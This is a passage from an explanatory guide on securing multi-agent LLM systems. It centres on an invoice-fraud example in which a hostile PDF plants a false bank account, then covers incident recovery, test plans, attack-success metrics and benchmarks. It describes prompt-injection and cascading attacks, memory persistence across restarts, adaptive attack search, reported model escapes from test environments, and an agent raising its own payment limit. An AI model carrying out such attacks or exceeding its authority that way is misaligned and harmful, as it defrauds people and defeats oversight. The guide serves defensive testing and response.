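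| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The results support using several kinds of control, because each helped most against different attacks. For example, role-scoped tools stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool but did little overall, because agents could still misuse the tools they were allowed to use.

The exact figures are less reliable. The four results for the combined defence average 3.2%, not 4.2%. A group with four kinds of attack has 200 attempts per model, so its success rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, yet the table lists 4.6% and 1.2%. The sanitiser also had no effect on messages between agents, which is odd because it supposedly checks them all. The 2.8% for signed messages is surprising too, because a hijacked agent can validly sign a hostile message.

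The attackers did not adapt to the defences. The researchers revised failed attack texts, but only to get past the written instructions, and then used a fixed set. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. Even if the 4.2% success rate were accurate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 50 invoices costs almost nothing.

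The paper did not measure how many ordinary tasks the system still completed. It reports a delay of 4.7% and a false-positive rate of 2.3% for the sanitiser's classifier. A typical task in the system involves 15 messages. If the 2.3% applies to each message independently, the classifier would wrongly flag at least one message in about 30% of tasks. Whether that matters depends on whether the system drops a flagged message, asks for a new one or waits for a person.

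### Preparing for an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. NSA's announcement (2026) encouraged every organisation that uses this technology to adopt the practices, since incidents can also happen after deployment. The practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

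In this guidance, the term "control incident" covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told an agent to take. An agent that raised its own payment limit to finish a task would count. The term excludes actions that result from prompt injection, such as those caused by the hostile invoice. Much of the advice still applies to both kinds of incident, because the company has to stop the agents and repair the damage either way.

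NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, and software that carries out those responses. In the invoice system, the software could suspend payments to a supplier after an unconfirmed change of account, and suspend all payments if there is evidence of a hijacked orchestrator. Deciding this beforehand saves time and prevents a weak alarm from stopping payments to every supplier. The agencies also recommend regular drills and mapping the places where an agent could leave something that persists.

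Another recommendation is to give outsiders a way to report incidents. The real furniture supplier may be the first to notice the fraud, when its €8,400 doesn't arrive. Whoever answers the phone should know how to get payments to the fraudulent account suspended, instead of treating the call as a routine late-payment complaint.

CyberScoop reports that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. This advice is easier to follow in the invoice system than at a frontier AI company. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is so much data to examine. The invoice company can use ordinary software to check account numbers and have people review the few cases that remain.

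### Why stopping the source is not enough

Suppose the furniture supplier phones two weeks after the hostile invoice arrived. The company blocks the fraudster's email address and deletes the message, but the false account is still in the register, and the records agent has copied it into a monthly summary. The orchestrator has saved a note that this supplier announces account changes by email, and a helper agent has inherited the note. The reviewer has approved two more invoices, which the payments agent will pay on Friday.

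None of this still depends on the original email. Cutting off the mail reader wouldn't help, because it has already passed on the request. Restarting the agents would clear their current conversations but not their files, which is how AgentWorm survived five restarts. Researchers have studied recovery less than prevention, so a company can't assume that a product that stops attacks well will also help repair the damage.

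Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in an abstract for an event that NIST (2026) held in May that every phase of the standard response process needs rethinking when the target is an autonomous agent. Reinstalling a conventional program usually restores its normal behaviour. An agent also acts on its memory, so the attack may continue if a clean installation loads the old memory.

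### Repairing the invoice system

The company can repair the system in six steps:

1. **Freeze authority.** Software suspends payments, register changes, writing to memory and the creation of new agents. Staff save copies of the logs, memories and files as evidence.
2. **Trace copies.** Starting from the hostile PDF, investigators list what each agent wrote after reading it, which agents read that, and what they wrote in turn. The search covers memory, shared files, scheduled tasks and any agents created since.
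3. **Revoke credentials.** Staff cancel the tokens of every affected agent and its helpers, and replace any password or key those agents could read.
4. **Roll back.** Staff restore the register and the agents' memories to their state before the PDF arrived. They then re-enter genuine changes from sources the attack could not have altered.
5. **Reopen group decisions.** Staff cancel every approval that relied on the false account or on a compromised reviewer. Fresh reviewers judge those invoices again from the original evidence.
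6. **Verify before restarting.** Staff send the hostile invoice and several variants to an isolated copy of the repaired system. They check that no account changes, restart the copy and check again.

The order matters because, if staff restored the register before the freeze, an agent that still had the false note could change the account back. The freeze has to work through the tools and credentials, since a hijacked orchestrator may not obey an instruction to stop. The third step is easier if, under the delegation rules, cancelling one token also cancels every token that came from it.

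Tracing is the hardest step. A text search finds exact copies of the account number but misses a note such as "this supplier has changed banks". To find such a note, investigators need a record of what each agent had read when it wrote the note. As with the untrusted label, almost everything can look suspect under such a record, so investigators should start with what could do the most harm, such as account numbers, permissions and standing instructions.

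The trace also shows which backup is safe to restore. Yesterday's backup contains the false account, because the attack began two weeks ago. Restoring one from before the attack removes the false account but also two weeks of genuine changes. If the register has had 300 changes since then, staff may prefer to remove only the affected entries. This is quicker but leaves any copy that the trace missed, so a full rollback is safer when the logs are incomplete.

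The company may be unable to undo some effects, even if it asks its bank to recall the €8,400. Those affected need to know quickly so that they can protect themselves. The final stage of the federal practices covers coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In this case, the company should at least contact the supplier, the bank and the police.

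The repair may have blocked only the wording of the old invoice, so passing a test with that invoice is not enough to justify restarting payments. The company should also check its original security requirement, that every account number in the register matches the one an employee confirmed by phone. If agents can still change an account without that confirmation, the system is still vulnerable and payments should stay suspended.

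The federal guidance recommends that senior leaders take part in decisions to pause or restart, after hearing about the risks. For the invoice system, that could be the finance director, who can weigh the risk of another fraud against the harm to suppliers waiting for payment. The restart can also be gradual. Payments to accounts the attack did not affect could resume first, with a low limit, while a person approves all other payments.

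## Testing a design before release

Before a company restarts a repaired system, it attacks an isolated copy. It should do the same on a larger scale before a new system handles real money. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an attack path and a property to protect, for example that a hostile invoice never leads to a payment into an unconfirmed account.
2. Run the whole system with its real instructions, tools and permissions, but with a fake bank.
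3. Run a comparison. If a single agent could suffer the same attack, give one agent the same tasks and tools. If the property exists only between agents, keep the agents and change one relation between them.
4. Record the stage at which each attack stopped.
5. Measure ordinary work separately, in runs without an attack.
6. Repeat the attacks with attackers who know the defences and can adapt to them.

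Hagag and colleagues' comparison of 13 arrangements is a good model for steps three to five. It kept the tasks and scoring rules fixed, but dividing the roles also changed which agent held which tools, so the results can't separate the effects of those two changes.

### What 44 evaluations compared

Few published evaluations include the third step. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems.

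| What the audit looked for | Evaluations it applied to | Evaluations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| A single-agent comparison, where the attack has a single-agent counterpart | 21 | 6 |
| A comparison that varies a relation, where no such counterpart exists | 36 | 12 |
| A graph of which events depended on which, where the evaluation used full traces | 20 | 1 |
| Membership that could change during a run | 44 | 2 |

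The first two groups overlap because one evaluation can cover several effects. The counts depend on the auditors' judgement of which attacks have a single-agent counterpart, but changing a few of those judgements would not eliminate gaps this large. The 15 evaluations in the first group that lack a single-agent run show that an attack works against several agents, but a designer can't tell from them whether to change the connections between agents or fix one agent.

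A full trace may show that one agent read a hostile invoice, a second changed the register and a third made the payment, without showing that each event caused the next. Yang and colleagues recommend drawing the dependencies and then testing them by replaying the run with one element changed. In the invoice system, the team could replay a fraud after replacing the account number in the mail reader's report with the genuine one, and check where the money goes.

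In the two evaluations with changing membership, agents could create helpers, but one administrator ran everything. A company that admits suppliers' agents therefore has to write its own tests for admitting and removing them. For example, it could revoke a supplier's agent halfway through a task and check that everything the agent started also stops.

### What a success rate counts

Thirteen of the 44 evaluations calculate an attack success rate, but they count different things. Suppose an attacker sends 50 messages in one run. One message gives the attacker control of one of the system's five agents, but the payment software blocks the theft. The attack success rate is 2% per message, 20% per agent and 100% per run, or 0% if only a stolen payment counts as success.

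A low attack success rate per message can still mean a high rate per run. If each message has a 2% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the messages depend on the same weakness, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the rate per run will be lower, so the team should measure that rate directly. Yang and colleagues suggest including the unit in the metric's name, as in "per-message attack success rate", and defining the event that counts as success.

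A report of zero successful attacks should include the number of runs. If an attack works 3% of the time, the probability that it fails in all of 100 independent runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero successes in 100 runs therefore rules out success rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. It does not rule out a rate of 1%, because an attack with that rate would fail in all 100 runs more than a third of the time. For larger tests, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no successes.

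These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Reid and colleagues warn that finding no failures does not prove a system is safe, and they consider deliberate attacks a better way to find rare failures than many repetitions under normal conditions.

### Benchmarks a team can borrow

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for "agent cascading injection". *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) defined this as an attack that enters through one agent and compromises others that trust its output. The benchmark has 1,356 cases, each of which combines a harmless task in maths, coding, science or medicine with one of 28 attacks. The attacks enter through an agent's input, its role description or a message in transit. Each is designed to divert the system from its task, make it fail or extract secrets.

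The benchmark covers six existing systems and measures how many tasks each solves with and without an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. Its index of spread averages the success rates for different compromised agents, giving more weight to agents further from the final answer. If attacks succeed 60% of the time from an agent one link away and 20% from an agent three links away, the index is (1 × 60 + 3 × 20) ÷ 4 = 30%.

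Ordinary work needs its own score, since a system can resist attacks simply by being incapable. With GPT-4o-mini, attempts to hijack a system called CAMEL on medical tasks never succeeded. But CAMEL solved only 7% of those tasks when not under attack, and An and colleagues conclude that it was often unable to carry out the attacker's instructions either.

They also tested defences. The table shows results for MetaGPT on coding tasks, with attack success rates in the last three columns.

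| Defence | Harmless tasks solved | Hijacking | Disruption | Extracting secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 60.4% |
| Repeating the original task | 51.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| AGrail, an agent that checks for safety | 6.7% | 11.7% | 96.9% | 19.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.1% | 46.4% | 92.9% | 42.9% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 44.4% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 9.8% |

Repeating the task stopped disruption but made secrets easier to extract, probably because extraction attacks hide the theft inside the legitimate task. G-Safeguard's designers had tested it on simpler groups of agents that decided by majority vote. The defences themselves may cause some of the increase in disruption, since a system that already fails most of its tasks is easy to count as disrupted.

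An and colleagues designed ACI-Sentinel, which removes whatever the task doesn't need from an agent's working information. They report that it outperforms all the other defences, but it doesn't do so against every attack. In the AgentVerse system, it raised the success rate of disruption attacks from 60.4% to 73.8%. A team should therefore examine the results for each kind of attack separately, because an average can hide an attack that the defence makes more successful.

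The invoice company could add its own system through the benchmark's interfaces, but it would have to write new tasks. The main measures are based on the final answer, so they would not detect a false account left in the register. The models tested are also old.

RiskLab, a toolkit for studying risks that arise between agents, is more useful for varying one relation at a time. Teams can configure the parts of an experiment and add their own detectors. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the study that RiskLab accompanies, covers 15 scenarios, including agents that compete for resources and tasks that change meaning as agents pass them on. It varies the topology, signs of authority, mix of agents or incentives while keeping roles, instructions and goals fixed. It uses a measure set beforehand, outside the agents, to determine whether the failure occurred. A team could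 use the same approach to test whether the reviewer approves more bad invoices when a request appears to come from the finance director.

*EAIR* (2026) applies a similar method to simulated company workflows. In its testbed, a team can change a deadline or an incentive while keeping the underlying risk the same, to see which conditions cause a failure and whether a repair prevents it. To test how harmful content spreads between agents, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest NetSafe, which places the content in some agents and measures how far it travels in different topologies.

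### Breaking messages on purpose

Systems also have to cope with messages that go wrong without an attacker. Chaos engineering tests this by deliberately causing failures. Chaos Monkey, for instance, shut down parts of Netflix's service at random. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposed applying chaos engineering to language-model agents. *MA-Mesh* (2026) stops agents mid-task, alters their prompts, corrupts their messages, or combines all three.

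Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 tests on 100 web, programming and office tasks. They dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with outdated ones, and ran the same tasks without faults for comparison. In 318 of the 16,200 faulty runs planned for the main test, the fault never reached its target, so they excluded those runs. A company that tests attacks should also check that each attack reached its target, because a hostile text that no agent read would otherwise count as a success for the defence.

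The faults that were hardest to notice left the message readable. Among failures with complete detection records, 76.2% of those caused by missing content gave no immediate sign, compared with 26.3% of those caused by altered content. When evidence for the final decision was late or never arrived, every failure was immediately visible. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The run counted as a failure because of this missing evidence, even though the final answer was correct. In the invoice system, software should hold any invoice whose delivery record is missing, even if a reviewer has approved it.

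Success also depended on the layout. In a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker, 3.3% of runs with a fault succeeded, compared with 53.0% when the worker also had a direct link to the decision-maker. The test favoured the extra link because faults in the worker's message to the verifier never affected the copy sent directly. An extra link could also let a hostile message bypass the verifier, so a designer who adds one for reliability should repeat the attack tests.

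The effect of a delay is harder to measure because agents' running times vary anyway. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. A few very slow runs must have raised the average, and some of them might have been slow without the delay. A team testing a design therefore needs to repeat runs both with and without the delay.

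Fault tests can also show whether the logs are good enough to diagnose a failure. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents a benchmark that injects faults into tools, models, safety filters and messages between agents, and tests whether someone could diagnose them from the recorded traces. The invoice company could give an employee the logs of a faulty run and see whether they can find where the fault occurred.

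### A test plan for the invoice system

Suppose the invoice system now has two reviewers with different evidence, and a payment tool that refuses any account an employee hasn't confirmed by phone. The company could run the following tests.

| Test | What runs | Runs | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | The whole system on genuine invoices, 40 of them from suppliers that have changed banks | 400 | Invoices paid correctly and on time |
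| Known attacks | The whole system on 400 different hostile invoices | 400 | The stage each attack reached |
| Single agent | One agent with all the tools, on both sets of invoices | 800 | The same two results |
| Reviewers | Both reviewers on 400 bad invoices, first with the same evidence and then with different evidence | 800 | Bad invoices that both approve |
| Informed attackers | The whole system on attacks revised to beat its defences | 400 | The stage each attack reached |
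| Faults | The whole system with five kinds of fault on each of four links, 20 times each | 400 | Wrong, double or missing payments |

This makes 3,200 runs, which would take about 38,000 calls to models and tools at 12 calls per run. The hostile invoices should all be different, because running 40 invoices ten times each would mostly measure how the system handles those 40. Each attack should cover two simulated days, so that an account number planted on Monday can affect a payment on Tuesday. Software restores the register and the agents' memories before the next run.

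The single agent keeps the payment tool's check, so the comparison shows whether dividing the work changes how often a false account enters the register or a bad invoice gets approved.

For the informed attacks, the company should give testers the agents' instructions, a list of the checks and the logs of failed attempts. The testers can then adapt An and colleagues' method for creating attacks. Software makes variants of an attack, tries them on the target systems and keeps the one that a judging model scores highest for harm and resemblance to normal text. The testers should run this search with the company's defences on and count any attack that succeeds during the search as a failure of the system.

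The company could release the system if it meets all of these conditions:

- No run sends money to an unconfirmed account.
- The system pays at least 380 of the 400 genuine invoices correctly and on time.
- With different evidence, both reviewers approve no more than 12 of the 400 bad invoices.
- Every fault ends in a correct payment or in a hold that an employee can see.

These numbers are examples. The finance director should set the actual ones before the first run, because it is tempting to accept whatever the system achieved after seeing the results.

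Even if none of the 400 attacks causes a wrong payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, 200 fraudulent invoices a year could lead to one or two fraudulent payments. The company therefore also needs programmers to inspect the payment check, which is ordinary software and much easier to verify than an agent. If the record of stages shows that 390 of the 400 attacks reached the payment tool, a single programming error in the check could let nearly all of them through.

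If a test fails, the team should fix the cause and start again with new invoices. Repeating the test until the system passes by luck would defeat its purpose. A system that sends money to the wrong account in 0.5% of attacks has a 13% chance of passing a 400-run test and about an even chance of passing at least once in five tries.

### When to test again

Reid and colleagues point out that changing an agent's instructions or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. When An and colleagues ran the CORBA blocking attack on systems with the same topology but different role descriptions, its success ranged from nearly complete to very low.

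| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | Every test, including the reviewers' shared errors |
| New agent | The system map, then every attack path that can reach the agent or pass through it |
| New tool | Known and informed attacks that could lead any agent to use it |
| New link | Faults on that link, and attacks that use it to avoid a check |
| New or longer-lasting memory | Attacks that plant something in one session and use it in a later one |
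| New instructions or role description | Ordinary work and attacks that involve that agent |

A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the company should use a fixed version where it can. For each test, Yang and colleagues recommend recording the model, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the software that judges the result. Without this record, the company can't tell whether a different result comes from the change it made.

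A short test after a minor edit is better than none, but 50 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. The company should repeat the full test before a change that gives agents more authority.

### Signs of a weak claim

Suppose a vendor says that its product blocks 99% of attacks on multi-agent systems. A buyer should be suspicious if any of the following is true:

- The vendor doesn't define an attack, so the 99% could be per message, per agent or per run.
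- The vendor gives no number of attempts, or its testers wrote all the attacks before they had seen the defence.
- There is no figure for ordinary work, so the product may block attacks by blocking nearly everything.
- The vendor gives only an average over several kinds of attack.
- The test checked final answers but not internal messages, memory or actions.
- The vendor says the threat comes from interaction but never ran a single agent or varied a relation.
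- The tests used other models, tools or connections, and the vendor won't let the buyer repeat them on its own system.
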